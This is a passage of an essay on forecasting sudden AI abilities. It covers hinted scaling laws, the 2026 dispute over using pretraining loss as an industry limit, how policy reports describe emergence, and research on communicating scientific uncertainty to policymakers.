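A row of scores near zero gives a forecaster no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by giving the small models help. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. As the help increases, accuracy rises smoothly, even for models that almost always fail without it. Extra help has much the same effect as extra scale, so one curve can describe both. In its simplest form, the curve is

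accuracy ≈ σ(aC + bH + c),

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The researchers fit a, b and c to the small models' results, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do on its own. Their full version adds a floor and a ceiling.

Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, researchers forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The true score was 25.9 percent, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. A standard curve fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and harder tests, including the AIME mathematics competition, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. These results are substantial evidence, which Wei had not seen in 2023, that small models can be used to forecast the score that people care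 about.

It still falls short of an early-warning system. The researchers kept the large models' scores out of the fit, but those models already existed. The 3-point result also relied on help from a stronger outside model that was given the solutions. The forecasts were poor when the helper came from the same family as the tested models, and a frontier developer may have no stronger model to use. Revealing part of a written solution avoids that problem, but only if someone already has a correct solution. Chance also affects the forecasts. On GSM8K, the average error was 3.3 points with several training runs for most model sizes and 10.2 points with only one.

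The method suits some of the explainer's examples better than others. To test whether a model could exploit software flaws, an evaluator could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model finish it. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this approach for multi-step tasks generally but have not tried it on safety tests. They estimate that one attempt by a leading model at a simulated cyberattack used by the UK AI Security Institute costs about $3,000 to $5,000. At that rate, 1,000 attempts to catch a rare success would cost $3 million to $5 million, so the method could save a lot of money. It helps least with studies like RAND's, in which teams write open-ended plans, because there is no single correct solution to reveal. Woodside thought a smooth measure would be hardest to find for this kind of task.

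A measure designed for the task can also do better than general loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used results from the first 80,000 steps of a model's training to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a description, the forecast from loss was off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a measure based on example solutions. Both had fitted the early results well, so a close fit to past data did not guarantee a good forecast. Predicting the same model later in its training is probably easier than predicting a new and larger one.

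### Scale after reinforcement learning

All these forecasts become harder when a model's abilities depend on more than pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Developers used it heavily to build reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models often give better answers when allowed to reason for longer. "Scale" now has to include the compute used for reinforcement learning and for each answer, as well as the parameters, text and pretraining compute that Wei and colleagues considered.

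Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index of general ability and finds that it grew 90 percent faster from April 2024, which happened to be the month the explainer was published. Epoch AI notes that this roughly matches the rise of reasoning models, though the timing alone can't prove the cause. The index's slope changed without any single dramatic jump, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected too little progress.

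Researchers have begun looking for scaling laws that cover both pretraining and post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint law to models with 20 million to 680 million parameters. To test the law, the researchers removed all runs of one model size, refitted it and predicted the missing results. They warn readers to expect at least as much error in predictions for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, which are still tiny by 2026 standards, as in the test on the largest size.

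### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

In late 2026 the gap between loss and ability became a practical issue in proposals to slow AI development. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay with the company's record of pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes its argument for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported the essay as a call for limits that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can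 get*.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began resolving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose only from about 37 percent to 47 percent, while their abilities changed greatly.

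Loss has an advantage as a limit because developers can forecast it, so before an expensive training run they could know roughly where the new model would fall. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, accepts that loss is an excellent research tool. But in his 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says it has serious drawbacks as a limit, above all because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured on Anthropic's own index.

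| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both reasoning models. o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. A limit based on loss alone would not separate those two models.

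Kaplan also objects that developers could shift their figures by changing how they train or test a model. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the values. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". According to oaoage, Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

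*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov's study of reasoning models that anyone can download, gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If this result holds elsewhere, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold for the leading companies' private models, especially once a limit had left them with no other way to improve.

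Developers would also have to decide where to set the limit. OpenAI can link a loss of about 0.76 to progress on open mathematical problems because it has trained models on both sides of that value. Developers have no such record for a dangerous ability that no model yet has, and the work of Du and colleagues suggests that scores on easier tasks may not show how close the threshold is.

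## Ways of presenting the dispute to non-specialists

Woodside was one of several writers who tried to explain sudden abilities to policymakers between 2024 and 2026. Readers of these explanations would have formed quite different ideas of what researchers disagreed about, and readers of one would not have learned that researchers disagreed.

### Accounts from 2024 to 2026

Three weeks before the explainer appeared, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, posted a one-page introduction titled *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024). It defines emergent behaviour as a significant new capability that appears suddenly after a small and gradual change. It compares this to water that stays in its container until it boils, a hot room that can burst into flames all at once, and carpenter ants, which are harmless in small numbers but can destroy a house as a colony.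 The overview tells policymakers to assume that more advanced systems will have new kinds of abilities, including dangerous ones.

A reader would take sudden jumps for an established fact, because the overview leaves out the Stanford critique, which was then almost a year old. Some of its examples also concern something other than model size. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, began to value king safety in chess after 32,000 training steps, but this happened within one training run, so it is no evidence that larger models gain abilities that smaller ones lack. The comparison to boiling water conveys suddenness but not surprise, since anyone with a thermometer can predict when water will boil. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) still applies the comparison to new AI abilities and then calls their exact nature unpredictable.

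The overview's advice doesn't depend on abilities appearing suddenly. GPT-1 could answer only very basic questions in 2018, while GPT-4 could debug code and diagnose diseases, and that progress alone is a reason to expect further abilities. But readers who expect them because AI was compared to boiling water may dismiss both the analogy and the warning when they hear the critique.

Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the phrase "emergent abilities" was itself dangerous. In an essay in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), he separated two meanings of each word. Something can be emergent because it was hard to predict or because it did not exist before. An ability can be a task people can use the model for, or a capacity inside the model that lets it do the task. Combining these meanings gives four claims, which the table illustrates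 with examples from biology.

| | Task | Inner capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to predict** | Nobody knows how well the next model will answer questions about laboratory methods. | Nobody knows whether a larger model will form its own working picture of biochemistry. |
| **Newly existing** | A system built to predict text turns out to be useful for explaining laboratory methods, though it only recombines patterns from its training data. | A larger model has formed such a picture and uses it to solve problems that no human has solved. |

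London thinks officials can handle the claims about tasks in the usual way, because they know roughly what could happen and can put probabilities on it. The claims about inner capacities are harder to handle. A model that reasons about biochemistry for itself might help someone make a weapon that nobody has imagined, and officials can't put a probability on an event they haven't thought of. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. People who face it often guard against the worst outcome, however unlikely. A government that mistakes a modest claim about tasks for a claim about new capacities might therefore give up on stopping the spread of biological weapons, or treat another country's language models as a breach of the ban on them. It might also restrict AI research in ways that violate people's rights.

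London wants researchers to state each claim precisely enough to test, and to test it before they publicise it. One of the essay's examples comes from Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who renamed the objects in planning problems but kept the structure the same. The models' performance fell to almost nothing, so they had probably relied on familiar wording. Those models predate reasoning systems, and the result is a poor guide to what models can do in 2026, but the test design is still sound.

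The essay teaches readers to ask which claim someone is making, but it doesn't present the dispute itself. Neither axis of the table covers suddenness, and any of the four claims could be true of a gradual or an abrupt change. London cites the Stanford critique only in passing, next to studies of planning and causal reasoning, as if it too had tested what goes on inside a model, when it had only rescored results. The scheme of four numbered claims is also hard to keep in mind, and the essay itself gives the wrong number at one point.

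A more drastic proposal from 2024 was that machine learning should never have adopted the word. "Emerge" already had an everyday meaning, and the philosopher G. H. Lewes had given it a technical one in 1875. The newer usage can also be circular, because some researchers define large language models partly by their emergent abilities, while Wei and colleagues define those abilities as ones that only larger models have. Bad vocabulary did cause some of the alarm, but a better word would not help anyone predict whether a dangerous ability will arrive without warning. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, keeps the word and calls for a tighter, formal definition.

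### Three editions of an international report

Governments commissioned their own account of the science after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its three editions so far each describe this dispute differently.

The first is the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024). It presents a debate over whether abilities appear gradually or suddenly and how far ahead they can be predicted. It explains that some abilities look more gradual under continuous metrics, and it leaves the question of prediction open. This account, two short paragraphs long, is close to the real dispute. Its weak point is that it suggests a different metric may make an ability predictable further in advance, while later work found that a smooth curve can still be hard to extend.

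The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) drops the argument about metrics and attributes the disagreement to definitions, some of which require suddenness while others don't. A reader would think that researchers disagreed only about what a word means. The same chapter's glossary adds another meaning, in which "emergent behaviour" is anything that developers or users did not explicitly program or intend.

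In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presented the jumps as fact. It states that specific capabilities "can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily", and that researchers disagree only about how unpredictable the jumps are. Its example is the addition of large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. Earlier editions had used addition as an example of an ability that appears at a certain scale. A jump caused by prompting needs a different response because it can happen after a model's release.

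Someone who read all three would think scientists first debated whether jumps happen, then what to call them, and finally agreed that they do happen. The evidence did move partly in that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during training. Unlike the February report, it explains both why people doubted the jumps and why those doubts did not apply to every case, and it does so in one paragraph.

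### Experiments on uncertainty and disagreement

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments, with 38,947 participants in total, on how people respond when a text admits that scientists are unsure. It distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty: disagreement among experts or studies, gaps in knowledge, numerical ranges, and the general possibility that scientific knowledge will change. Disagreement accounted for most of the cases in which readers became less likely to believe a message, trust its source or follow its advice, and Gustafson and Rice found no case in which it had the opposite effect overall. Numerical ranges did no harm in their review and sometimes helped.

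Telling readers that scientists disagree usually does little harm. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans, using texts about climate change, labels on genetically modified food, and dangerous machinery. Most had no significant effect. Disagreement had a small negative effect, and only for climate change. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 articles and measured effects in d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Disagreement made attitudes slightly more negative (d = −0.12) but did not affect credibility. With a difference that small, the answers of people who read about the disagreement overlap almost completely with those of people who didn't.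 Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09). Unlike the earlier review, they found that technical uncertainty, such as a numerical range, made attitudes more negative (d = −0.15), though that figure is based on only three results.

The wording of uncertainty can affect readers' trust more than the uncertainty itself. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one text, readers learned that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the numbers by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by only 0.15. The range had almost no effect on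 trust in the people who produced the figures. The researchers also tested a range in a real article on the BBC News website, and found no loss of trust among the 1,531 readers who answered questions. Calling a number "estimated" had little effect because readers didn't notice that the word signalled uncertainty.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. Still, a writer in 2026 could replace a vague sentence such as "Researchers are uncertain whether they can predict new abilities" with the measured error of the forecasts that use hints, and add that nobody has tried these forecasts on dangerous abilities.

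People differ widely in how they read words such as "likely". David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 percent. Many readers took it to mean a probability much closer to 50 percent, and printing the number beside the phrase helped. When Woodside writes that models "sometimes" have unpredicted abilities, a reader could take that to mean one ability in three or one in a hundred.

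Derek Koehler's 2016 experiment on false balance is probably the most relevant to someone describing two opposing papers. All participants saw how many economists on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the panel, even though they had the full count in front of them. Gustafson and Rice list the study with 393 participants and record lower belief as well as lower perceived certainty. The dispute over sudden abilities has no such count, so readers have even less information to correct that impression.

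When presenters mention uncertainty also matters. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review of health research, describes an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines. Trust in a government representative fell when the vaccines turned out to be less effective than the representative had first stated, but it fell less among people whose first message had mentioned uncertainty. Other studies in the review suggest that telling readers in advance that scientific advice will change also helps. Both findings are relevant to AI, which changes so quickly that a confident summary can be out of date within months.

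All this evidence has two large gaps: the participants were students and other members of the public, and the topics were mostly health, the environment and official statistics. Gustafson and Rice list no sample of policymakers, and none of the experiments described here used legislators or their staff. A congressional aide reads for work, can call an expert, and may already have a position to defend. Having a position could matter a great deal, because in one vaccine study in the review, news of scientific disagreement strengthened the views of both supporters and opponents.

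Most of the experiments also measure whether readers still believe and trust the message, and Gustafson and Rice deliberately left out studies of whether people had understood it correctly. Belief and trust are the wrong measures for this purpose, because a reader who becomes less certain when experts really do disagree has understood the text. The findings can help writers avoid needless damage to trust, but they can't show which account of the dispute would best inform an official.

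### Choices for a writer

A writer first has to decide whether to give a verdict. One reason to give one is that officials have little time and must act on something. Another is Koehler's result, which suggests that two opposing quotations will make a field look more divided than it is. On the other hand, the Stanford HAI article and the House letter both gave verdicts in 2023 that went beyond the evidence. Reporting both sides also keeps experts accountable. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* argues for showing disagreement among experts. It recommends that expert bodies publish minority reports, as US Supreme Court judges publish dissents, so that the public can see where scientific advice contains value judgments.

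Giving both sides equal weight is misleading only when the evidence favors one of them. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, describe giving each position as much weight as its evidence supports. A writer who did that in this dispute would conclude, with reasons, that scoring produced some of the jumps, that others remain, and that nobody can yet reliably forecast dangerous abilities. In April 2024 a careful writer could have said nearly the same, but with less confidence that other jumps remain.

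The word "emergent" is harder to avoid than its critics suggest, because policymakers will meet it in letters, reports and the press and will need to understand it there. But it now has at least three meanings in documents written for governments. The best argument for replacing it is that plain words force the writer to be specific. "Emergent" blurs suddenness and unpredictability, though an ability can appear suddenly when everyone expected it or gradually when nobody was watching. Writers can get most of the benefit of replacing the word by explaining it once and then using "sudden" or "unpredicted", whichever they mean.

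Stating what each side concedes makes a dispute look smaller, which is fair in this case. It may also reduce the effect of disagreement on readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment on climate news in which expert disagreement made people see the science as more uncertain, while added context had the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have tested concessions themselves. The risk is that advocates can quote one side's concession and omit the other's. An explainer creates the same distortion if it includes only one concession or cuts the qualification that came with it.

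The last choice is whether to look for advice that holds whichever side is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does this with four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It warns officials against both underestimating new capabilities and overreacting to advances that may have little practical effect, and recommends planning for several scenarios at once. Such advice stays useful when new papers come out, and people who disagree about the science can still act on it together. It also tends to be bland, because it favors measures few people oppose, such as more research or better planning.

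Some decisions do depend on the answer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will not leap far ahead as developers steadily add resources. The paper concedes that smooth metrics may not support this assumption, partly because people often discover a new ability by finding the model useful, which depends on the all-or-nothing score. A government can start building tests for hacking ability without settling the dispute, but it needs a view on how far abilities can jump between tests to decide how much more computing power a developer may use before testing again.
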